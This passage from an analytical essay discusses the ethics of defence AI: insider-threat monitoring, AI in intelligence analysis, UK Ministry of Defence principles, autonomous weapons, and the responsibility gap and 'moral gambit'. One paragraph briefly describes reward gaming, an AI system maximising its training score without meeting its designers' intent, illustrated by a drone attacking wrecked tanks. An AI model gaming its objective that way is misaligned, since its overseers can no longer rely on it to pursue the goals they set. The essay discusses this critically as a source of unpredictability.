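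To justify the detector, the base would have to compare it with less intrusive options, such as restricting who can open which files. To make it just and transparent, auditors would check whether false alarms fall more heavily on some groups, such as people with tremors, who move a mouse differently. A security officer would need the power to dismiss alerts and stop the system before it locked people out. The base would also have to keep testing the detector, because working habits change and a spy could alter theirs slowly enough for the software to accept the new pattern.

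If an officer suspends an innocent clerk because of an alert, the officer is responsible under the linear approach. But the alert may have occurred because the supplier trained the detector on day-shift data, as the contract required, and a manager later moved the clerk to nights for good reasons. Under the radial approach, the supplier and the manager are answerable too, even though neither did anything wrong.

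None of this settles whether catching four leakers justifies watching 9,995 innocent people. The authors identify loss of privacy as the clear risk of such monitoring, yet none of their five principles is about privacy. It can only be considered when weighing risks against benefits, and the authors don't say how much weight to give each. They warn readers not to follow the principles "as an algorithm".

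### AI in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies face the same problem on a much larger scale. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) reviewed the literature on AI that helps analysts interpret the information an agency has collected. They screened 131 texts and drew their themes from 87. AI can transcribe and translate, pick out items for an analyst to read, and look for patterns in behaviour. In one study, a neural network searched about 35,000 square miles of China for missile sites and was as accurate as human analysts, at 90%, and eighty times faster.

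Blanchard and Taddeo found no example of AI successfully predicting an individual's terrorist activity. Attacks are rare and terrorists share no consistent profile, so a system has little to learn from.

They group the ethical challenges under five headings:

- **Intrusion.** Some scholars argue that filtering people's messages by computer does negligible harm if no analyst reads them. Blanchard and Taddeo disagree, because surveillance can harm groups and institutions as well as individuals, and because AI's appetite for data encourages agencies to collect more. They want agencies to assess whether data are relevant to a specific purpose before collecting them.
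- **Explainability and accountability.** Analysts can't defend a conclusion if they don't know how the software reached it. The review recommends models that people can interpret, along with ethics-based auditing.
- **Bias.** EMBERS, an American system for forecasting events such as civil unrest, was used in Latin America. It judged the emotional tone of text partly from scores that American college students had given to English words in the 1990s. Analysts should be able to inspect the data behind a system, and diverse teams should check it.
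- **Authoritarianism and political security.** AI makes mass surveillance cheaper for authoritarian governments and may tempt democratic ones. An independent body should review each justification for using AI and explain the risks to the public.
- **Collaboration and classification.** Shared platforms may expose sources or lose the context that analysts pass on by word of mouth. Agencies should check that their staff and procedures are ready before they adopt AI.

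Ethics-based auditing is a structured check of whether a system and the decisions around it meet stated principles. An agency first writes down principles specific enough for a breach to be obvious. It then checks each stage of the system's life, from design to retirement. The review recommends a 40-item protocol that Floridi, Taddeo and others had developed for the EU's AI rules. The protocol names the person who must confirm each item.

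The advice to use interpretable models is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a finding that simple models often perform as well as complex ones when the data are structured, such as tables with meaningful columns. But much intelligence consists of photographs, recordings and free text. The review's own example of success, the search for missile sites, used a deep neural network on satellite images.

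Blanchard and Taddeo acknowledge that their evidence is limited because agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret, the literature is mainly American, and some of it concerns predictive policing rather than intelligence. Their review also predates current language models. It discusses language models mainly as tools for translation and summary, but a model in 2026 can search, compare sources and draft a whole assessment, which gives the analyst many more steps to check.

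### Are the principles too abstract to guide anyone?

Critics have called AI ethics principles meaningless and toothless, and there is some evidence for this. In a 2018 experiment, software developers and students responded to ethical dilemmas in much the same way whether or not they had seen a code of ethics.

Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, accept much of the criticism. They argue that institutions worsen the problem by leaving engineers and junior staff to interpret the principles, a practice they call "ethics devolution". They propose instead an independent ethics board that includes experts in AI, military ethics and law, and representatives of the armed forces, technology suppliers, civil society and bodies such as the Red Cross. The board works in three steps.

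The board begins by choosing a level of abstraction at which to describe the system's life. Taddeo and her co-authors suggest six stages: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. For each stage, the board records who is accountable and what could go wrong. It would miss risks if it used too few stages, and its guidance would become unwieldy if it used too many.

The board then interprets each principle by its purpose, as a court may interpret a constitution, and turns it into requirements that a project must meet before moving to the next stage. The authors apply the Ministry of Defence's principle of "human-centricity" to procurement and suggest four requirements: an analysis of ethical risks with a plan to reduce them, a cost–benefit analysis, evidence that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives, and proof that the supplier is transparent.

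Finally, the board decides which principle should prevail when two conflict, and under what conditions. For example, one system may be more robust but less transparent than another. The board could tolerate some secrecy from the supplier of a support system, but much less from the supplier of a weapon, because a weapon's failure would do more harm.

This is a good answer to who should decide, but only a partial answer to what they should decide. A base that wanted the staff detector would now have to show in a cost–benefit analysis that the intrusion was proportionate, but judging proportionality was the original difficulty. Reading a principle by its purpose may not help either, because people often disagree about the purpose. A general might see human-centricity mainly as a duty to protect soldiers, and a Red Cross lawyer as a duty to protect civilians. The authors hope that the board will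 reach a consensus that everyone can accept as fair. They describe their requirements as purely hypothetical, since no such board had produced them.

### Who should do the auditing?

In a companion paper, *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) set out five choices that shape any guidance: how to model the system's life cycle, whom to involve, what accountability is for, how to audit, and how to make systems transparent and traceable. They argue that these seemingly technical choices have moral consequences.

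Internal auditors of the staff detector, for example, could read classified logs and talk to the people who run it, but they would be assessing their own organisation's work. External auditors would be more impartial, but might see only what the base chose to show them. Blanchard and colleagues say that the choice should depend on the system's risks. They also suggest compromises, such as putting independent members on an internal ethics board or publishing case studies for outsiders to examine.

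The auditors must also choose what to measure. A false-alarm rate is easy to track, but a manager could lower it by making the detector less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more spies. In interviews, staff might say they had stopped working late for fear of triggering an alert, which no error rate would show, but interviews take time and are harder to compare from year to year. The authors want both kinds of evidence, and warn that numbers alone encourage superficial compliance. For the detector, internal staff could sensibly check error rates every month, while security-cleared outsiders review once a year whether the monitoring is still justified.

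Blanchard and colleagues criticise American guidance because it gives developers questions, such as whether they have "clearly defined tasks", but no description of a good answer. Their own advice on involving stakeholders has the same weakness, since it is largely a list of questions about whom to involve, how and when, which they leave each organisation to answer.

### The Ministry of Defence's principles

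Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own five principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), after consulting over 100 experts for more than 18 months. Taddeo sat on the ethics panel that advised on them. The five principles overlap heavily with the 2021 principles, but they apply to every use of AI, including weapons.

| Taddeo and colleagues | Closest principle of the Ministry of Defence | Main difference |
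|---|---|---|
| Justified and overridable uses | Human-centricity | The ministry weighs effects on people, but does not require a procedure for reversing the decision to use AI |
| Just and transparent systems and processes | Understanding; bias and harm mitigation | The ministry wants systems or their outputs to be auditable, but does not require independent scrutiny of suppliers |
| Human moral responsibility | Responsibility | The ministry requires clear lines of accountability before use, with no radial approach |
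| Meaningful human control | Part of responsibility | The ministry lets the level of control vary and sets no minimum |
| Reliable AI systems | Reliability | Very similar |

The ministry does better on privacy, which it mentions under both harm mitigation and reliability. The biggest disagreement is over control. The ministry holds that people can control a system by setting its limits in advance, without supervising it in real time. Its example is a ship's defences, which may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than anyone could react. The 2021 principles don't cover weapons, so they don't rule out such defences. They do appear to rule out an automated cyber counter-attack that nobody could stop in time, whereas the ministry's principles might allow one.

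The two documents also differ in spirit. The ministry says that its approach should "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI.

### What can the ethics panel do?

The Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel can question and advise officials, but it can't make decisions or block a project. In 2022 the ministry called it an "informal advisory board" and said it had played no part in policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety. The ministry now describes a wider role on the panel's official web page, where it says the panel offers advice and challenge on the full range of policies relevant to ethical AI.

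In 2023 the campaign group Drone Wars UK obtained some of the panel's papers through a freedom of information request. The group's *Military AI* (2023) reported that guidance on applying the principles was still in draft and that the ministry refused to publish the panel's minutes, although independent members had repeatedly called for openness. At a House of Lords committee the same year, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, questioned Taddeo about the panel's mixed membership. The headline of the group's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023) quoted the reply "More should be done". The committee's final report that December asked the government to extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons and make its work more transparent.

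The ministry has since published the minutes. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025), which record the panel's tenth meeting, the chair promised to keep publishing them routinely. The eleventh meeting, with Blanchard as guest speaker, came more than nine months later, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Eleven meetings in almost five years is not much scrutiny for a department that wants to use AI throughout its work.

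The panel also falls short of the independent board that Taddeo and her co-authors proposed in 2024. The ministry appoints the panel's members, and a ministry official chairs it. In 2022, five of the 15 members came from the ministry or the armed forces and another worked for the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, though the panel also included the co-founder of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The 2024 method would let officials and suppliers take part but would not let the ministry control the board. Taddeo declared her seat on the panel as a competing interest in the paper setting out that method, while the companion paper on auditing and other choices declares no conflict of interest.

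### From principles to rules

British policy has become more specific since the panel's critics complained about draft guidance. In November 2024 the ministry issued a directive called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which tells its teams how to apply the five principles throughout a system's life. Senior officers responsible for AI ethics now oversee this work in different parts of the ministry, and some observed the panel's meeting in February 2025. The rules are internal, so the ministry still judges its own compliance.

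The pressure to adopt AI has grown too. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee complained of a gap between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and reality. The government's Strategic Defence Review that June called for much greater use of AI and autonomy, including a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Such a network would be hard to place in the 2021 framework, because the same data could support both logistics and air strikes.

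Taddeo's 2024 book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, extends that framework to weapons. It combines digital ethics with just war theory and covers the three purposes in order, starting with support uses, for which its main case is intelligence analysis, followed by cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons. Classifying intelligence analysis as support raises the same problem as the missile warning system, because an analyst's report may determine whom a weapon kills.

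## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something nobody foresaw?

The 2021 principles for defence AI left out the use of physical force. Taddeo took up that subject with Alexander Blanchard, starting with which weapons count as autonomous, a question diplomats had debated for years without agreeing.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

In a report they first wrote for the UN talks on these weapons, Taddeo and Blanchard compared the official definitions of several states and bodies such as NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The definitions differ mainly in how much independence a weapon needs to count as autonomous. The United States calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it, would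 qualify. British doctrine reserved the word for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon then did. China required several features at once, including that nobody can stop the weapon after launch and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

A government with a demanding definition can promise never to build autonomous weapons and still buy machines that others would call autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard therefore wanted a definition that doesn't settle in advance whether the weapons are acceptable. In theirs, an autonomous weapons system is an artificial agent that:

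- can change its own internal states to reach a goal, without another agent's direct intervention (switching from searching to attacking, for example);
- may also be able to change the rules it follows, so as to succeed in changing surroundings;
- is there to exert physical force against a person or object, and can identify, select and attack its target without another agent's intervention.

The definition depends on what the weapon can do, so a weapon is still autonomous even if its operators choose to approve every shot. Taddeo and Blanchard regard the ability to adapt as the feature that sets their definition apart, and say their argument about responsibility depends on it. But this ability is optional in the definition (a weapon "may" have it), so the Harpy would qualify without learning anything in flight.

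Britain has since chosen not to define autonomous weapons. Taddeo gave evidence in 2023 to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. The committee's report that December urged the government to adopt a working definition and to ensure human control throughout a weapon's life. In its February 2024 response, the government declined to adopt a definition, arguing that a narrow one could soon be out of date and could hinder international talks. It also said that the existing law of war was enough.

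### Why is the weapon's behaviour hard to predict?

Predictability is how well one can say in advance what an AI system will do. In a 2022 report on national security for the Alan Turing Institute, Taddeo, Marta Ziosi, Andreas Tsamados, Luca Gilli and Shalini Kurapati distinguish it from correctness. A drone that reaches the right target by a route nobody expected is still unpredictable.

Some causes of unforeseen behaviour are technical. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that learning machines might develop strategies that "baffle their programmer". A system may also maximise the score its designers set without doing what they wanted. A drone, for example, might score well in training by attacking wrecked tanks. Neural networks are harder to predict than simpler models such as decision trees, and an enemy can mislead them with tiny changes to their input.

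A weapon's setting can also make its behaviour hard to foresee. Taddeo and Blanchard borrow an example from Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher on military technology, about a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone never malfunctions, its operators can't know which way it will turn because they don't know what is in the tunnels. In war, an enemy also tries to make it turn the wrong way.

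Testing every case in advance is possible in principle but impractical. Suppose only 30 yes-or-no facts about a scene affect the weapon's behaviour, such as whether it is raining or a vehicle is moving. These facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and testing every combination at one per second would take about 34 years. A real street has far more than 30 relevant facts, and many are matters of degree.

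### The responsibility gap

Taddeo and Blanchard set out their argument about responsibility in 2022. They begin from the widely shared view that only people can be morally responsible for what a weapon does, because machines have no intentions and no understanding of blame. On the traditional account, it is fair to hold a person responsible for an effect only if four conditions hold:

1. The person intended the effect.
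2. The person's decision or action caused it.
3. The person understood what the effects would be and whether they were right or wrong.
4. The person was free to choose otherwise.

They set aside freedom of choice, which raises the same puzzles with or without AI, and argue that autonomous weapons undermine the other three conditions. Dozens of people may each make a harmless decision about a weapon, and together those decisions may cause harm that none of them intended. The weapon may also behave in a way that nobody foresaw, so nobody could have weighed the consequences. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no human can fairly be blamed.

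Their case against the causal condition is odd. They point out that someone can intend one effect, which then causes another that the person never intended. But an officer who launches a weapon still causes what follows, so the missing element is again intention.

It is also doubtful that blame requires intention. We blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though the driver didn't intend to. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that people can be negligent when they overlook a fault they should have prevented, but say that unforeseen behaviour is different because it can arise from a system that is working as designed. But someone who launches a weapon where civilians live, knowing that it is unpredictable, seems a lot like the driver, so the responsibility gap is probably narrower than Taddeo and Blanchard suggest.

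Taddeo and Blanchard consider several ways of filling the responsibility gap and reject them all. One is to blame the whole group that made and used the weapon. But a group deserves blame as a group only if it has shared intentions, and a programmer, a parts supplier and an officer may know nothing of one another's work. Another is to blame whoever holds high office, on the theory that they accepted this responsibility when they took the job. Taddeo and Blanchard think this makes responsibility nominal and produces scapegoats.

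A third option is to follow the chain of command. In military ethics, commanders are responsible for their subordinates because they know more than their subordinates and can stop them. But with autonomous weapons, a junior specialist may understand the risks better than a general, because reports lose detail as they move up the ranks. A general can also hardly prevent something nobody could foresee. The last option is Floridi's "radial" approach, which holds everyone in the network fully responsible. But it isn't meant to assign blame, and Taddeo and Blanchard think blame is part of what the victims of a weapon are owed.

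This differs considerably from the 2021 principles, which relied on the chain of command and Floridi's approach to assign responsibility for other defence uses of AI. Neither was adequate for weapons.

### Accepting the blame in advance

Their alternative is the "moral gambit". Someone who designs, develops or deploys an autonomous weapon accepts responsibility beforehand for everything it may do, including what nobody foresaw, and hopes that nothing goes wrong. Nobody can order them to do this. For the responsibility to be "meaningful", it must be justified by the person's part in events and fair given what they could know. The person must also accept that praise or blame applies to their own character and not just to their official role.

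Taddeo and Blanchard say that people who proceed with an unpredictable weapon take the gambit by doing so, but also that this responsibility "is accepted, not attributed". This is a problem if an officer launches the weapon but refuses to accept responsibility. If launching it counts as acceptance, the refusal makes no difference and the responsibility isn't really voluntary. If it doesn't, the responsibility gap reopens for the least scrupulous officers, who most need to be blamed.

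For armed forces that want to use non-lethal autonomous weapons, Taddeo and Blanchard make eight recommendations:

1. Buy systems whose workings people can interpret directly, since after-the-fact explanations of an opaque model may be inaccurate.
2. Assess which features make target selection unpredictable, and improve them.
3. Give the decision to people who understand both the technology and the place where they will use it.
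4. Keep records of the system's design, development and purchase, and pass them on promptly.
5. Justify each decision to use or not use the weapon by its risks, its benefits and military necessity.
6. Take measures to keep the effects non-lethal, such as a remote off switch.
7. Set up a process for finding mistakes and compensating for them, without letting this replace personal blame.
8. Carry out ethics-based audits of the weapon and of how the force buys and deploys it.

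Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, is impatient with this kind of list. She argues that research on making military AI "responsible" concentrates on design and legal compliance and has not bridged the gap. She thinks responsibility means answering to the people affected by the force, as people rather than data points. Taddeo and Blanchard share some of that concern and say that accepting responsibility is a minimum of care owed to those affected, but almost all of their recommendations concern the people who fire the weapon.

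### Why not lethal weapons?

Taddeo and Blanchard would forbid the gambit for lethal autonomous weapons even if someone were willing to take it, because it puts other people's lives at stake. For civilians, they appeal to the principle of distinction, because using a weapon that may unpredictably select the wrong human target doesn't respect civilians' immunity from attack.

Soldiers are a harder case, since many philosophers think that soldiers give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that soldiers give it up on the condition that the killing is militarily necessary and not careless. An autonomous weapon is so much faster than a human enemy that it would seldom be necessary to use one against people, except perhaps when a nation's survival was at stake. And if a soldier dies because a machine unexpectedly selected the wrong target, the death results from a risk that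 someone else chose to take. In her 2024 book, Taddeo likewise bases her case against lethal autonomous weapons on necessity and distinction.

The argument about carelessness may rule out too much. Artillery crews often fire at places they can't see and kill soldiers they didn't know were there, and few people think this alone makes artillery immoral. Taddeo and Blanchard admit that a non-lethal weapon can kill by accident, so using one also gambles with lives. The two gambits differ in probability, and Taddeo and Blanchard leave the acceptable level of risk to further research.

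### Would anyone really pay?

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski accepts the ban on lethal autonomous weapons for the sake of argument and asks what would happen to an officer who took the gambit with a non-lethal one and lost. He argues that the officer would probably face no consequences. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody, even though human operators controlled the drone and newspapers around the world covered the deaths. Chomanski doubts that the Pentagon would be stricter about damage from a non-lethal autonomous weapon. American commanders decide whether to prosecute their own troops, and most voters and politicians know little about military affairs. Responsibility would then exist only in name, as in the schemes that Taddeo and Blanchard reject.

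Chomanski also considers what happens if armed forces do enforce the rules. Officers might then refuse to use a weapon that would save lives, because people blame them more for what they do than for what they fail to do. He compares this with American drug regulation. In the early 1980s, reviewers were ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, but a supervisor held it back because a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

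The evidence he gives suggests that leniency is the more likely problem. Any scheme that relies on armed forces to discipline themselves has the same problem, so it doesn't count against the gambit in particular. Leniency would still matter if Taddeo and Blanchard replied that they were writing about moral responsibility, not legal punishment. They expect the prospect of blame to make officers careful, and an officer who has watched colleagues escape blame has less reason to be careful.

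### A defence of lethal autonomy

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Erich Riesen opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. He begins with the principle that a state fighting a just war shouldn't expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, which other philosophers have used to defend remotely piloted drones. He extends it to psychological and moral risk, including trauma and guilt. He argues that if an autonomous weapon complied with the laws of war as reliably as a piloted drone, it would spare young soldiers all three risks. A machine can also take the risk of holding its fire, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Riesen mentions one engineer's hope for a "dream-machine" that would attack weapons and leave the people carrying them alive.

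He sees no responsibility gap. He thinks blame would move from soldiers to commanders, companies and the bodies that decide how many errors are tolerable, and he considers this an improvement. He compares guilt to pain, arguing that it is better for a hundred people to suffer one unit each than for one person to suffer a hundred. Taddeo and Blanchard fear that responsibility spread so widely no longer means much to anybody.

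Riesen disagrees more deeply with Taddeo and Blanchard about prediction. He would be satisfied if the weapons made no more mistakes overall than people do, even if nobody could predict the individual ones. Taddeo and Blanchard want someone to foresee what a particular weapon may do in the particular setting where it is used. Riesen's standard seems more reasonable, since we don't demand such foresight about human soldiers. But an error rate is informative only while conditions resemble those of the tests, and an enemy has good reason to change them. Riesen says that his standard is one for future weapons to meet, and he stops short of endorsing their use all things considered.

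He also rejects the objection that wars that are safer for soldiers will be more frequent, because it applies to any technology that protects them. He has some support here from Blanchard and Taddeo, who argued in 2022 that principles about going to war are not the best basis for objecting to these weapons.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, operators had sent the drone to the station, and its software then chose the final target. Its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded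 nearby.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous, listed in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), is good but indirect. The group of about six drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. They carried small Nvidia computers, and on one computer Ukrainian experts found images of the terrain and code showing what the drone was to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Most of the evidence comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Other reports, such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), relay the same investigation without adding independent confirmation.

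Two Ukrainian reports from before that investigation help a little. Three days before the strike, Костенко (2026) relayed a claim, in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, that Russia was using large numbers of autonomous drones of this type in Zaporizhzhia. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* confirms the attack itself and gives an early toll of two dead and nine injured.

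Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by purpose, not effect, and they count the destruction of equipment as a non-lethal purpose. The drone sent to blow up propane tanks would therefore be non-lethal, even though it killed three people. In an earlier attack near Bakhmut, ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes that attack as probably the first time autonomous drones killed anyone. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area that "we know everything will be dead". Those drones were lethal by purpose, so nobody could permissibly take the gambit with them, but the drone that killed civilians falls into the category where the gambit is sometimes allowed.

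Taddeo and Blanchard's theory would not have allowed this attack. They require a high level of assurance that the risk of accidental deaths is as low as possible, and nobody could give that assurance for explosives aimed at fuel tanks in a city. They also mention the conditions of deployment alongside purpose when they distinguish lethal from non-lethal weapons. Their theory reaches the right answer, but the label "non-lethal" plays no part in reaching it, and a government could easily use that label to make such an attack sound acceptable.

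Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Perhaps nobody did, but the risk to bystanders was obvious. The drone had trouble in flight, as a much simpler one might have, and the AI's choice of target doesn't seem to have been at fault. The people who sent it can be blamed for recklessness even if they never accepted responsibility. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) goes further and says that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz expects few prosecutions, because international criminal law focuses on intent tied to a specific attack.

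Moffett also points out that the most controversial military AI so far has helped people choose targets. An American strike on 28 February 2026 killed more than 156 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab, Iran. An inquiry later found that outdated data still marked the school as part of a military compound. Taddeo's work on autonomous weapons is less useful in such a case, where the machine did nothing unforeseen and the failure was that nobody checked.

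### What are governments prepared to agree?

Moffett reports that more than 70 states backed treaty negotiations in early September 2026, and that in November governments meeting at the UN in Geneva decided to start developing rules. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. A report that government experts drafted for the conference covers human control before and during a weapon's use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once an enemy jams a drone's signals, only what its operators did before launch can count, so they may escape liability for whatever it then attacks.

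Taddeo and Blanchard consider every deployment of a lethal autonomous weapon morally unacceptable, which is stricter than anything governments have agreed. But their position is more permissive than that of the Red Cross, which, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also criticises the experts' report for giving technology companies no responsibility. Under the gambit, engineers who knowingly build a weapon would be responsible, but probably not Nvidia, whose computer is used in the Russian drones but was made for civilian robots, and which says it doesn't sell the computer in Russia. If the negotiators ban lethal autonomous weapons but permit non-lethal ones, they will have to decide whether a drone that hunts for propane tanks in a city counts as non-lethal.
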